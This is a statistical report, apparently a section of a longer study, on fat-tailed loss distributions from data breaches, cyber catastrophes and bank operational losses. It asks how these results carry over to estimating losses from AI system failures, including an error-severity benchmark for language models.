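In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 US data breaches of all sizes from 2005 to September 2015. The lognormal was the only one that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject (p = 0.21). That p-value is probably too high, because they fitted and tested the lognormal on the same breaches and describe no correction for this. The lognormal also fits less well for breaches of more than a million records.

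Edwards and colleagues found no growth in the size or number of breaches, whether malicious or negligent, even when they looked only at breaches of at least 500,000 records. The security firm Symantec had reported a 493% rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, but correcting the figure for one large breach reduced the rise to 282%. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches from a distribution that never changed, the total number of exposed records rose by that much in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

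The third study found that large breaches were getting larger. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, merged two databases and analysed the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records reported worldwide between January 2007 and April 2015. Breaches that large were fewer than a tenth of the total but accounted for over 99% of the records. These large breaches occurred at a steady rate of about 76 a year, but the tail got fatter, with α falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. By the end of the period, a breach ten times larger was only 2.3 times rarer. The study also estimated that no breach could exceed about 200 million records.

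### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree about the distribution mainly because they fitted different sets of breaches. Half of the malicious breaches in the lognormal study involved fewer than about 3,100 records, while the two power-law studies included only breaches of at least 50,000 or 70,000 records. No power law fits the whole range, so rejecting one over that range is not evidence against a power law in the tail.

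The lognormal and the power law are nearly the same in the tail. The lognormal that Edwards and colleagues fitted to malicious breaches has a σ of about 3.3. Its apparent tail exponent rises from 0.45 at 70,000 records to 0.66 at a million, 0.85 at 10 million and 1.05 at 100 million. A power law fitted to everything above 70,000 records would have an α of about 0.57, close to what the other studies found. Edwards and colleagues call the earlier power-law tail indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal. But the lognormal has a finite mean, about 680,000 records, while the uncapped power law's mean is infinite.

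The disagreement about the trend is harder to explain. The two studies cover almost the same period, so timing can't explain much of it, though one covers only the US and the other the whole world. The models also allow for different kinds of change. The lognormal models let the size of the typical breach change over time but hold the spread constant, so they could miss a tail that gets fatter while the typical breach stays the same.

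The evidence for a falling α is also modest. Letting α change over time improves the log-likelihood by 3.7, which makes the data about 40 times as probable. Edwards and colleagues chose their models with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. With 619 breaches, the trend would have to improve the log-likelihood by at least 3.2 to meet that criterion, so it would only just pass.

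*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) suggests that the trend is confined to hacking. It covers 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records each, up to September 2017. For hacks, α fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. Accidental disclosures, thefts by insiders and losses of laptops and other devices showed no clear trend. Only 60% of the malicious breaches in the lognormal study were hacks, so the others may have diluted any growth.

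### A cap that had already been broken

When α is below 1, the mean depends heavily on the cap. The 2016 model for breaches above 50,000 records has an estimated cap of roughly 200 million records, which gives an average breach of about 6 million in 2015. If the cap were 10 billion and α stayed the same, the average would be 68 million.

Wheatley and colleagues estimated the cap by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the logarithms of the 50 largest breaches. The shape parameter ξ was clearly negative, which implies an upper limit. They expected the limit to rise by half over the next five years, to about 300 million.

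Yahoo lost data on nearly 3 billion accounts, about 15 times the estimated maximum. The theft took place in 2013, before anyone had estimated that maximum, but it was missing from the record at the time. Its full size became public only in 2017.

The next table compares what different models would have predicted in 2015. The power-law predictions assume 76 breaches a year of more than 50,000 records each, while those from the lognormal use the fitted rate of 73 malicious US breaches a year of any size.

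| Model | Chance that a breach of 3 billion records comes to light within three years |
|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.37, cap of about 200 million | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0.3% |
| Power law, α = 0.7, no cap | 10% |
| Power law, α = 0.37, no cap | 98% |

Under the last model, we would expect about four such breaches in three years, which is too many. The largest breaches were rarer than a power law with such a low exponent implies. But it was a mistake to treat this shortage as evidence of a hard limit, because a lognormal distribution produces a similar bend in the tail without one.

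Wheatley and colleagues had warned that the limit might not hold. They pointed out that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users, and that the statistical method could not allow for a kind of event absent from its data. A count of the records in the world's largest databases would have given a better limit than the sizes of past breaches.

In the 2019 paper, Wheatley and colleagues assumed a cap of 10 billion records for their forecast instead of estimating one. They wrote that the true maximum was probably in the tens of billions and likely to grow. For hacks since 2014, a lognormal fitted about as well as a power law capped at the size of the Yahoo breach, and only the uncapped power law fitted significantly worse.

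The paper's forecast for the second half of 2018 had a median of 0.5 billion hacked records in the US and a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The paper says the outcome was close to the median but also reports it as 4.5 billion, which is nine times the median. The forecast was wide enough to fit either figure, so the outcome hardly tests the model.

Cyber incidents are often discovered late. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, measured the delays in Advisen, a commercial database of cyber incidents. On average, 182 days passed between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 before it entered the database. The second delay is long partly because Advisen added many old incidents between 2016 and 2018. Even so, the database tends to undercount incidents from recent years.

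### From stolen records to money

Large breaches cost much less per record than small ones. The 2019 paper by Wheatley and colleagues cites an average of $148 per record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, and media reports of $1 to $5 per record for breaches of more than 50 million. The Yahoo breach would have cost $444 billion at $148 per record, but $3 billion to $15 billion at the lower rates.

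If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records raised to the power b, then α for money is α for records divided by b. The same paper cites one estimate of 0.76 for b, from moderate breaches, and another of 0.3, from a sample that included much larger ones. If α for records is 0.43, α for money is 0.57 with the first estimate and 1.4 with the second. The mean cost of the same breaches could therefore be infinite or finite, depending on the estimate of b.

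It is better to fit the money losses directly where they are known. Eling and colleagues did this with two databases, Advisen and SAS OpRisk, which covers publicly reported operational losses above $100,000. They also fitted the number of people or records affected, using Advisen and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), the source of the lognormal study's data. These are their preferred estimates:

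| Measure and database | Cause | Losses in the tail | α | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, Advisen | Malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Money, Advisen | Negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| Money, SAS | Malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| Money, SAS | Negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| People affected, Advisen | Malicious | 332 | 0.82 | 0.70–0.95 |
| People affected, Advisen | Negligent | 27 | 0.74 | 0.35–1.14 |
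| Records, PRC | Malicious | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| Records, PRC | Negligent | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that the mean is infinite in most cases. The best estimates support this, but three of the four ranges for money losses include 1, so those losses don't settle whether the mean is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites earlier studies that put α for cyber losses lower, at 0.6 to 0.7. The choice of database can also matter more than sampling error. For malicious incidents, the range is 0.70 to 0.95 in Advisen and 0.38 to 0.48 in PRC, with no overlap.

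Advisen also had a usable financial loss for only 5,789 of its 111,253 incidents. To check whether large incidents were overrepresented, Eling and colleagues compared incidents in the six months before and after each state's disclosure law took effect. If companies had been hiding small incidents, the typical incident should have become smaller after the law. They found no clear change, but few incidents had the figures needed for the comparison.

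Their results don't resolve the dispute about trends. The paper's introduction says that α is falling for malicious incidents and steady or rising for negligent ones, but the results section describes nearly the reverse. They find no significant worsening in the overall distribution of losses, but malicious incidents became much more frequent.

### One event, many victims

A breach usually hits one organisation. Common-cause cyber events, in which one failure harms many organisations, are a closer comparison for whether one faulty AI model could harm thousands of firms at once, but there are far fewer such events.

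*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists estimated costs for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each at least $800 million. An earlier version of the list, described in The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, adjusted costs for inflation and left out attacks on a single company. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* gives a total of up to $310.4 billion for the 21 events then on the list, an average of about $15 billion. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government called the most costly in history, was below that average at $11.9 billion.

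The list's costs are rough estimates. It puts the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at $1.7 billion, while Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies alone lost $5.4 billion. Johansmeyer also has a professional interest in the subject. According to his slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), he is a reinsurance broker and studies how exaggerated fears of cyber war keep capital out of cyber insurance.

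Only six of the events are from the past decade, too few to estimate the tail. Henderson and colleagues therefore looked for smaller events of the same kind, which they call "cyber kittens". They used a language model to classify each cyber-insurance claim from 2020 to 2024 as a one-off or part of a wider event. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims, linked to over 5,000 claims. When they checked 600 claims by hand, they found four errors.

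Insurance claims don't show the full economic loss, because policies have deductibles and limits. The study instead measured each event by its number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims. All four catastrophes on Johansmeyer's list for those years were among the ten largest events by this measure, but the number of victims matched economic loss only loosely. CrowdStrike was the costliest of the four but ranked only third by number of victims, and an attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, ranked seventh.

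The fitted density exponent was 1.74, so the tail exponent α is 0.74, and an event of at least ten times the size is about 5.5 times rarer. The 95% range for α would be about 0.62 to 0.86 if all of the roughly 150 events were above the threshold, and wider if fewer were. Because the estimate of α is below 1, the mean number of victims is infinite if the power law holds and has no cap. The comparison with a lognormal was inconclusive, so Henderson and colleagues kept the plain power law as a worst case.

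They then estimated how often events larger than any in their data would occur. Their benchmark was the attack with the most victims, the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. They valued an event of that size at $2 billion.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Assumed loss | Average years between events | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $2 billion | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 | 40 |
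| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 | 621 |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 | 4,486 |

On this basis they consider cyber catastrophes a more acceptable risk for insurers than people generally think. Two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $200 billion each, and the insurance market survived them. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes six modelled cyber scenarios and likewise finds the losses generally insurable, but with significant uncertainty. Henderson and colleagues put those losses at $0.7 billion to $35 billion.

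The figure of 206 years is less reassuring than it looks. With α at 0.74 and a MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years, an event 100 times larger should happen about every 127 years. The published figure is higher because it averages the intervals from 10,000 resampled lists of events, some of which gave intervals of thousands of years. Someone with only one record of events should instead average the annual chance of such an event across the lists, and the result must be higher than 1 in 206.

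Nor is $200 billion an upper bound. With α at 0.74, each tenfold increase in size makes events ten times costlier but only 5.5 times rarer, so larger events contribute more to the expected cost:

| Size of event | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| $2 billion to $20 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $20 billion to $200 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $200 billion to $2 trillion | $3.7 billion |
| $2 trillion to $20 trillion | $6.7 billion |

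If losses were capped at $2 trillion, events above $200 billion would account for more than half of the expected cost of all events above $2 billion. An insurer could still cover the risk, since policy limits restrict what it pays. But others would bear the losses above those limits, so a risk can be insurable and still have a dangerous tail.

These calculations assume that losses are proportional to the number of victims. The mean loss would be finite if losses grew more slowly than the number of victims raised to the power 0.74. Some losses might instead grow faster than the number of victims, which would make the tail even fatter. This could happen, for example, if so many firms are down that their suppliers and customers can't switch to others.

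The model also does badly on the one check against a longer history. It predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years. Johansmeyer's list, which puts MOVEit at $1 billion, has nine events at least ten times as costly in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82% of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004, and only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as CrowdStrike. That explains much of the gap, but it also means the rate of large events has changed a lot, so five fairly calm years are a weak basis for predicting events that happen once in two centuries.

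### What carries over to AI

The breach results apply most directly to criminals who use AI to steal data. They target the same databases as other thieves, so α for stolen records should start out about the same, between 0.4 and 0.8. If AI only made breaches more frequent, the largest breaches would still grow.

Wheatley and colleagues noted that internet giants and governments hold far more data than most victims and guard it much better. If AI helped attackers overcome those defences, the largest possible breach could become much larger while ordinary breaches stayed the same size, and past breaches would give little warning of the change.

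Negligent breaches are a better comparison for AI failures than malicious ones. Their tails are about as fat, so harm can be fat-tailed without an attacker. But a single mistake can expose an entire database, while many AI errors affect only one customer or task. The comparison is therefore reasonable for an agent with access to all of a company's records, but much weaker for a chatbot that gives one person bad advice.

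The CrowdStrike outage resembles what could happen if a widely used AI model received a faulty update, but we shouldn't apply the α of 0.74 to such events. It reflects a software market where suppliers range from tiny to very large, so events can be of many sizes. A fault in one of the few models behind most AI agents might affect either a few users with unusual settings or nearly everyone, with little in between. A power law fitted to the small events would then give wrong estimates for the large ones.

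Cyber losses may also have limits that some AI losses lack. Johansmeyer argues that cyber catastrophes cost less than natural ones because they are easier to reverse. After a hurricane, crews have to repair tens of thousands of places, some hard to reach, whereas firms can often restore software from a copy. A developer can also withdraw a faulty AI model, but that won't undo a payment to a fraudster or a death from a wrong dose. The studies in this section measure records, victims and money, so they provide no evidence on whether deaths are thin-tailed or fat-tailed.

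The size of a loss also depends on how quickly people detect the problem. During NotPetya, companies that heard about the attack switched off their computers before it reached them, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that such reactions limit the worst losses. People notice immediately when a computer stops working, but an AI system that makes slightly wrong credit decisions can keep running for months, so people may react only after most of the harm is done.

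An analyst could still use cyber losses to set a prior for α, using the method for combining a short record with outside data. For money losses from AI-assisted attacks, a prior centred on about 0.9 would match the estimates by Eling and colleagues. Giving it the weight of about four losses would leave it wide enough to include both finite and infinite means. The prior should have even less weight for AI failures that spread through a shared model, because the cyber record contains so few events of that kind.

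## What bank operational losses show

Banks lose money when borrowers default or markets fall, but also when a clerk types the wrong amount, a trader hides a position or a computer fails. Regulators call the risk of this second kind of loss operational risk. Opdyke uses the definition from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. That definition covers losses from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, and from outside events. It includes legal costs but excludes losses from bad strategy or damage to reputation.

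Many AI failures fit this definition. The loss categories in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) already include software faults, model errors and system misoperation, so a bank whose AI system sent payments to the wrong accounts could record the loss under an existing category. Operational losses also resemble AI losses in that many are small, a few are ruinous, and firms are reluctant to disclose them. But banks that used their own loss models had to record every loss above a low threshold, such as €10,000, even if the press never reported it. Analysts therefore have far better records for banks than for AI, although they usually see the bank records only in pooled and anonymous form.

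### Eight business lines, six with an infinite mean

In 2002 the Basel Committee collected more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. In *The modelling of operational risk*, Moscadelli pooled them into eight business lines, such as retail banking and asset management, and used an extreme-value method to fit a tail to each. This method fitted the highest losses better than conventional insurance distributions did.

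*Infinite-mean models in risk management* reports tail exponents between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight business lines. A loss ten times larger was therefore 5 to 16 times rarer, depending on the business line. Six of the eight exponents were below 1, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level.

If every true exponent were exactly 1 and the business lines were independent, the chance of at least two significant results out of eight would be between 2% and 6%, depending on how the test is set up. The two significant results are therefore good evidence that at least one business line has an infinite-mean fit, but much weaker evidence that most do.

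### Why Italian losses had a thinner tail

Kley, Klüppelberg and Paterlini (2019), in *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph*, studied 145,473 losses that 33 Italian banking groups reported between 2003 and 2013. They totaled the losses for each of 575 weeks, grouped by type of event instead of business line. Every estimated tail exponent was above 1.

| Type of event | α | Share of all losses by value |
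|---|---|---|
| System failures | 1.30 | 1.2% |
| Errors in execution and processing | 1.43 | 23.3% |
| Damage to physical assets | 1.56 | 0.6% |
| Internal fraud | 1.64 | 13.1% |
| Clients, products and business practices | 1.69 | 43.8% |
| External fraud | 1.79 | 12.8% |
| Employment and workplace safety | 2.27 | 5.4% |

The two types that most resemble AI failures have the fattest tails. But the differences between types may be noise, because an α of 1.63 lies within the 99% range for all seven. Kley and colleagues used that common value in their model.

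Adding losses up by the week can make a tail look thinner than it is. Suppose α is 1.5 and the ordinary losses in a week come to about €100 million. A weekly total of €200 million then requires one extra loss of €100 million, and a total of €400 million requires one of €300 million. Because the extra loss must triple for the total to double, the larger total is 5.2 times rarer, while a single loss twice as large would be only 2.8 times rarer. This makes α look like 2.4. Kley and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the generalized Pareto distribution, whose separate scale parameter can account for a constant amount of ordinary losses.

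Using weekly totals can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. Adding up losses doesn't change the far tail's exponent, so if single losses have an α below 1, their weekly totals do too.

The threshold may matter more. Under the usual standard-error formula, the range Kley and colleagues give for employment losses implies that about 270 of the 575 weeks were above the threshold. A fit to nearly half of all weeks describes ordinary bad weeks as much as disastrous ones. If system failures had a similar number of weeks above their threshold, the 95% range for their α would be about 1.0 to 1.8, which only just excludes an infinite mean.

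Pooling different banks can have the opposite effect and make a tail look fatter. Suppose every bank's losses follow a power law with α = 1.5. Losses start at €10,000 at small banks and at €100,000 at one large bank, which supplies a tenth of the entries. In the pooled list, losses above €100,000 are only 7.8 times rarer than losses above €10,000, although they would be 32 times rarer at any small bank. The apparent α over that range is 0.89, which would mean an infinite mean, even though every bank's mean is finite. Above €100,000, the pooled losses follow the true exponent of 1.5.

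Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, warn that mixed or contaminated data can produce an infinite-mean fit. Powers (2010), in *Infinite‐mean losses*, shows that even simple modifications of exponential variables, which are thin-tailed, can produce an infinite mean. For example, if each bank's losses are exponential and the reciprocal of the average loss is also exponentially distributed across banks, the pooled losses have a survival function of the form 1/(1 + x), so α equals 1 and the mean is infinite.

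A fit to the pooled losses suits a regulator, because the next loss it deals with could come from any bank in the pool. But a small bank that uses the pooled exponent may badly overstate its own risk. So might a start-up with one chatbot if it used an exponent from a pool that includes the largest AI companies.

Pooling losses from banks with different reporting thresholds can distort the estimate of α. If half the banks report losses from €10,000 and the other half only from €100,000, and an analyst fits the whole list from €10,000, a true α of 1.5 is estimated at about 1.36, because the second group's losses below €100,000 are missing.

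The two studies also differ in country, period and grouping, so their data don't settle whether bank losses have a finite mean. Related evidence suggests fatter tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* cites an α of 0.65 for frauds detected in firms, and values that can be 1 or lower for cost overruns in IT projects. A reasonable prior for α in AI failures inside companies could range from about 0.7 to 1.6.

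### What an infinite mean does to a capital figure

Banks with approved models had to hold enough capital to cover their operational losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. When losses are fat-tailed, a year that bad usually contains one enormous loss, so the capital is roughly the size that a single loss has a 0.1% chance of exceeding during the year. With λ losses a year above the threshold u, that gives

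λ(u/x)^α = 0.001, and so x = u(1,000λ)^(1/α)

The table applies this to a business line with ten losses a year above €1 million. The last column gives the capital for two such lines together, if they are independent, as a multiple of the capital for one.

| α | Capital for one line | Two lines together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.63 | €280 million | 1.5 times |
| 1.2 | €2.2 billion | 1.8 times |
| 1 | €10 billion | 2 times |
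| 0.9 | €28 billion | 2.2 times |
| 0.7 | €520 billion | 2.7 times |

The capital implied by the lowest of Moscadelli's estimates is about 1,800 times the capital implied by the Italian estimate. The larger figure could exceed everything the bank owns, and no bank can hold that much in reserve. Capping losses would lower the figure, but its size would then depend largely on the cap chosen.

An infinite mean also reverses the usual argument for diversification. Two business lines produce twice as many losses as one, so capital has to rise to a level that each loss is half as likely to exceed. When α is below 1, that level is more than twice as high. The Basel Committee's default rule was to add up the capital figures for separate risks, giving no credit for diversification. Kley and colleagues point out that this sum is not an upper bound on the capital needed when α is below 1, and can even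 be a lower bound. If losses from AI systems had an α below 1, an insurer that sold more policies would see its capital needs grow faster than its premiums.

The bank cannot calculate the average size of losses that exceed the capital figure, because that average is infinite too. Moscadelli instead used a measure based on the median, which exists for any α.

All these figures assume that the bank knows α. The rules required at least five years of data, which in this example means about 50 losses. If the bank estimates α at 1.2 from 50 losses, the sampling error means that the capital could be anywhere between €410 million and €40 billion.

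### How banks gained and lost the right to use their own models

In its 2004 Basel II rules, the Basel Committee introduced the Advanced Measurement Approach, which let banks set capital with their own models. A bank needed its supervisor's approval to use it. The bank had to combine its own loss data with outside data, expert scenarios and an assessment of its controls, and an auditor or supervisor had to validate the system. But the Committee let the bank choose the distribution, as long as the method captured severe tail losses and met the one-in-a-thousand-year standard.

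In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to remove the option for banks to use their own models. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says that such modelling was inherently complex and that banks' practices differed too widely for their results to be comparable. It says this had made risk-weighted assets, the measure of risk against which regulators judge a bank's capital, more variable and had eroded confidence in capital ratios. The replacement is a single method based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. The final standard, the Committee's *Basel III* (2017), again names excessive variability as a problem to reduce.

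These reasons don't establish that bank losses are fat-tailed, but they are what one would expect if banks were extrapolating from short records of heavy-tailed losses. Opdyke (2017), in *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions*, cites a calculation that, even for a fairly light-tailed lognormal, a bank would need 50,000 to 100,000 years of losses to get within 10% of the right figure. That assumes the bank has chosen the right distribution, and he notes that the usual tests of fit often lead to the wrong one. Two careful banks with the same risk could therefore report very different capital.

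Practitioners disagree about how much the models were to blame. Hinchliffe's *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?* accepts that banks had failings but argues that regulators' failures also undermined the approach. Critics of the replacement, including the consultancy KPMG (quoted by Kley and colleagues), expect it to weaken banks' incentive to manage operational risk. A formula based on past losses and income also gives little warning of a new kind of failure. The withdrawal took longer in the United States, where the largest banks were still using their own models when regulators proposed the rewrite that FedFin's *Operational Risk-Based Capital Standards* describes.

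### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, later reconstructed the failure.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had installed new code on the system that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once activated that function. The switch worked as intended on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it started the old function.

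The old function used to stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and never retested the rest. So when 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders to the market without checking how many shares it had already traded. It made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, Getco (Finextra, *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*).

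Under the Basel categories, this loss was either a system failure or an execution error, and it would affect the estimated tail of whichever category it was put in. It would count as an AI loss under a definition that includes any automated system that makes decisions. A stricter definition would exclude it, because the router followed fixed rules and learned nothing. Even so, a firm could deploy an AI trading agent just as carelessly.

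For a tail estimate, the failure should be one entry of about $470 million, which includes Knight's $12 million settlement because operational losses include legal costs. Listing each trade separately would give 4 million entries with an average loss of about $115, and the disaster would disappear from the tail. The loss was much smaller than the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions because Knight could sell or buy back most of them near the original price. Other traders gained or lost when Knight's orders moved prices. A regulator might add their losses to the same event, but Knight's own record wouldn't include them.

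Knight's loss shows how little the size of a loss may depend on the size of the original task, though one event can't show whether such losses follow a power law. The SEC observed that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so its size depended mainly on how long Knight took to stop the system. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block orders.

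### What someone could certify about an AI loss model

An auditor who has to certify an AI loss model will have much less evidence than bank supervisors had. The model's most important output is the loss to expect once in a thousand years, which experience can hardly test. If losses actually exceed that figure once in 100 years, the model understates the chance tenfold, but a firm still has a 95% chance of going five years without such a loss.

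The auditor can at least test how sensitive the figure is to small changes in the data. In the banking example, with 50 losses and an estimated α of 1.2, adding one loss of €1 billion lowers the estimate to 1.05 and roughly triples the capital. *Bank capital for operational risk* reports that small changes in the data also have dramatic effects in real bank models. An auditor should be reluctant to certify any figure that one plausible loss could triple, however well the model fits the existing data.

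The same paper suggests that regulators set the key parameters and let each bank scale its capital to its own data. For AI, a regulator could set α for a whole class of systems, and each firm would estimate only how often its losses exceed the threshold. If α is fixed at 1.2, a 20% error in that frequency changes the capital by about 16%. Firms could no longer lower their capital by assuming a thinner tail, but if the regulator set α too high, they would all hold too little capital at once.

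Checking whether a control works is easier than estimating a tail exponent. An auditor could have checked in an afternoon whether Knight's $2 million limit stopped orders, and can check the same way whether an AI agent's spending limit works when the agent malfunctions. A working limit caps the loss from one agent, but not the loss from a fault that many agents share. If 10,000 agents each have a limit of $10,000, one faulty update could still cost $100 million.

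## Measuring the severity of language model errors directly

Testers can collect thousands of AI errors in a day, without waiting for accidents to happen or for journalists to report them. They also know how many questions they asked, so they can calculate error rates, which incident records don't allow. If tests could show how the damage from errors is distributed, researchers would have less need to rely on tail exponents from cyber and bank losses. So far, testers have mostly measured how serious errors look and how often they occur, and seldom how much they would cost.

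### An earthquake scale for wrong answers

Most benchmarks count a wrong date and an invented court ruling as one error each. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) instead scores how bad each error is. It put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models, covering eight subjects at five levels of difficulty. The hardest questions include traps meant to provoke made-up answers. Two other language models scored each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented), and a third decided the score if theirs differed by more than a point.

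Wang summarised each model's scores with the Gutenberg–Richter law from seismology, which relates the number N of earthquakes to their magnitude m:

log₁₀ N(magnitude ≥ m) = a − bm

With a slope b of 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point, and with a slope of 0.5 about three times rarer. A smaller slope therefore means that severe errors are more common relative to mild ones. The slope is estimated from the errors at or above a threshold m₀:

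b = 0.434 / (average score − m₀ + 0.25)

A constant slope means scores follow an exponential distribution. Wang found that an exponential fitted best for only four of the 21 models. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13, and a power law with a cutoff for the remaining four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model. Wang describes the 17 other models as having tails that fall more slowly than an exponential.

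The published counts don't support that description well. A stretched exponential can also fall faster than an exponential, and most of these scores seem to do so. The table gives errors per million questions for four of the models, based on a subset of 4,000 questions.

| Model | Any error | Score 1.5 or more | 2.5 or more | 3 or more | 3.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 587,000 | 150,000 | 11,000 | 4,260 | 500 |
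| Ministral-14B | 586,000 | 208,000 | 18,300 | 4,260 | 750 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 630,000 | 175,000 | 25,700 | 5,800 | 1,000 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 387,000 | 335,000 | 102,000 | 62,700 | 22,200 |

For DeepSeek-V3.2, errors scoring at least 1.5 are four times rarer than errors of any size. Errors scoring at least 2.5 are 14 times rarer than those scoring at least 1.5, and errors scoring at least 3.5 are 22 times rarer than those scoring at least 2.5. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, all three factors would be equal. In all 21 models, the frequency of errors falls by a larger factor between 1.5 and 2.5 than between 0.5 and 1.5.

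The rates are probably too high. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judging models gave a score of 2.5 or more about five times as often as a human expert did.

### Equal error rates, different slopes

Wang's main finding is that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other and slopes whose 95% ranges did not overlap. The number rises to 85 with what the paper calls human-consensus scores.

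The paper's main example is weak because it compares slopes fitted to different ranges of error scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got about 59% of questions wrong, and their slopes of 0.66 and 1.12 suggest that DeepSeek has the heavier tail. According to the full results, however, Wang fitted DeepSeek's slope to all 5,548 of its errors and Ministral's only to the 231 that scored 2.5 or more. The two models made errors scoring 3 or more equally often, and Ministral made more errors scoring 2.5 or more. Starting both fits at 2.5 gives slopes of about 0.93 and 1.12, and the gap between them is no larger than its standard error.

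The general finding holds up better. When Wang used the same threshold for every model, between 22 and 38 pairs still had clearly different slopes at thresholds from 1.5 to 2.5, though only two did at 3. Wang also compared how often models scored 3 or more, a simpler test that needs no slope, and found significant differences in 58 pairs with similar error rates.

### What the slope failed to predict

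Wang preregistered several predictions and reports the ones that failed. One failed prediction was that a slope fitted to errors on easy questions would predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The forecasts were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. Their ranking of the models matched the actual ranking only loosely, with a correlation of 0.44, below the 0.75 Wang had required.

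The average slope was almost the same for easy questions (0.92) and hard ones (0.96), so the slope doesn't explain the shortfall. Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. A company that tests an AI system on routine work could make the same mistake, because the test would not show how much more often the system fails when staff give it harder tasks.

The link between slope and model size is even less stable. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every answer, the correlation was −0.56 when each model had its own threshold and +0.84 when all of them had a threshold of 1.5. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but fabrications make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

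The counts per million support the opposite conclusion. Errors scored 3 or higher make up between 1.6% and 16% of all errors for the six smallest dense models, but only about 1% for the four largest. The slope doesn't reflect this difference because it describes only how scores are distributed above the threshold, and the threshold for several small models was 3, which leaves only three possible scores.

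The slope also depends on how many levels the scale has. Merging the nine levels into five produced a ranking of models that barely correlated with the original one (0.16).

### Why a bounded score cannot show a fat tail of damage

Wang acknowledges that a scale with eight positive values cannot support formal claims about heavy tails. More basically, the scoring rules set the maximum at 4, which gives no information about the largest possible loss. An invented court case scores 4 whether a student reads it out of curiosity or a lawyer cites it in a billion-dollar lawsuit. A slightly wrong number may score 0.5 in a quiz but kill someone in a dosing instruction.

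Suppose the loss from an error is D × E, where D depends on the error's severity score and E on how much people could lose by relying on the answer. If D is 1,000 times as large for the worst score as for the mildest, differences in score can change the loss by a factor of at most 1,000. Any further variation must come from E. If E is independent of the score and has a power-law tail with α = 1.2, losses also have a tail with α = 1.2, whatever the distribution of scores. Because D is bounded, losses are thin-tailed if E is.

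The same test results are therefore compatible with either kind of tail. D and E may not be independent, because people tend to check important answers more carefully. That could make losses less fat-tailed than the stakes, but a test that records only scores can't show whether it does. ERRORQUAKE also doesn't provide the ratio of damage between levels, which is needed to convert scores into an exponent.

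### Measuring amounts instead of scores

Some newer tests measure an amount directly instead of using a scoring rule. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a prompt makes a model produce an extremely long answer, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long answers waste computing power, so their length is closely related to a real cost.

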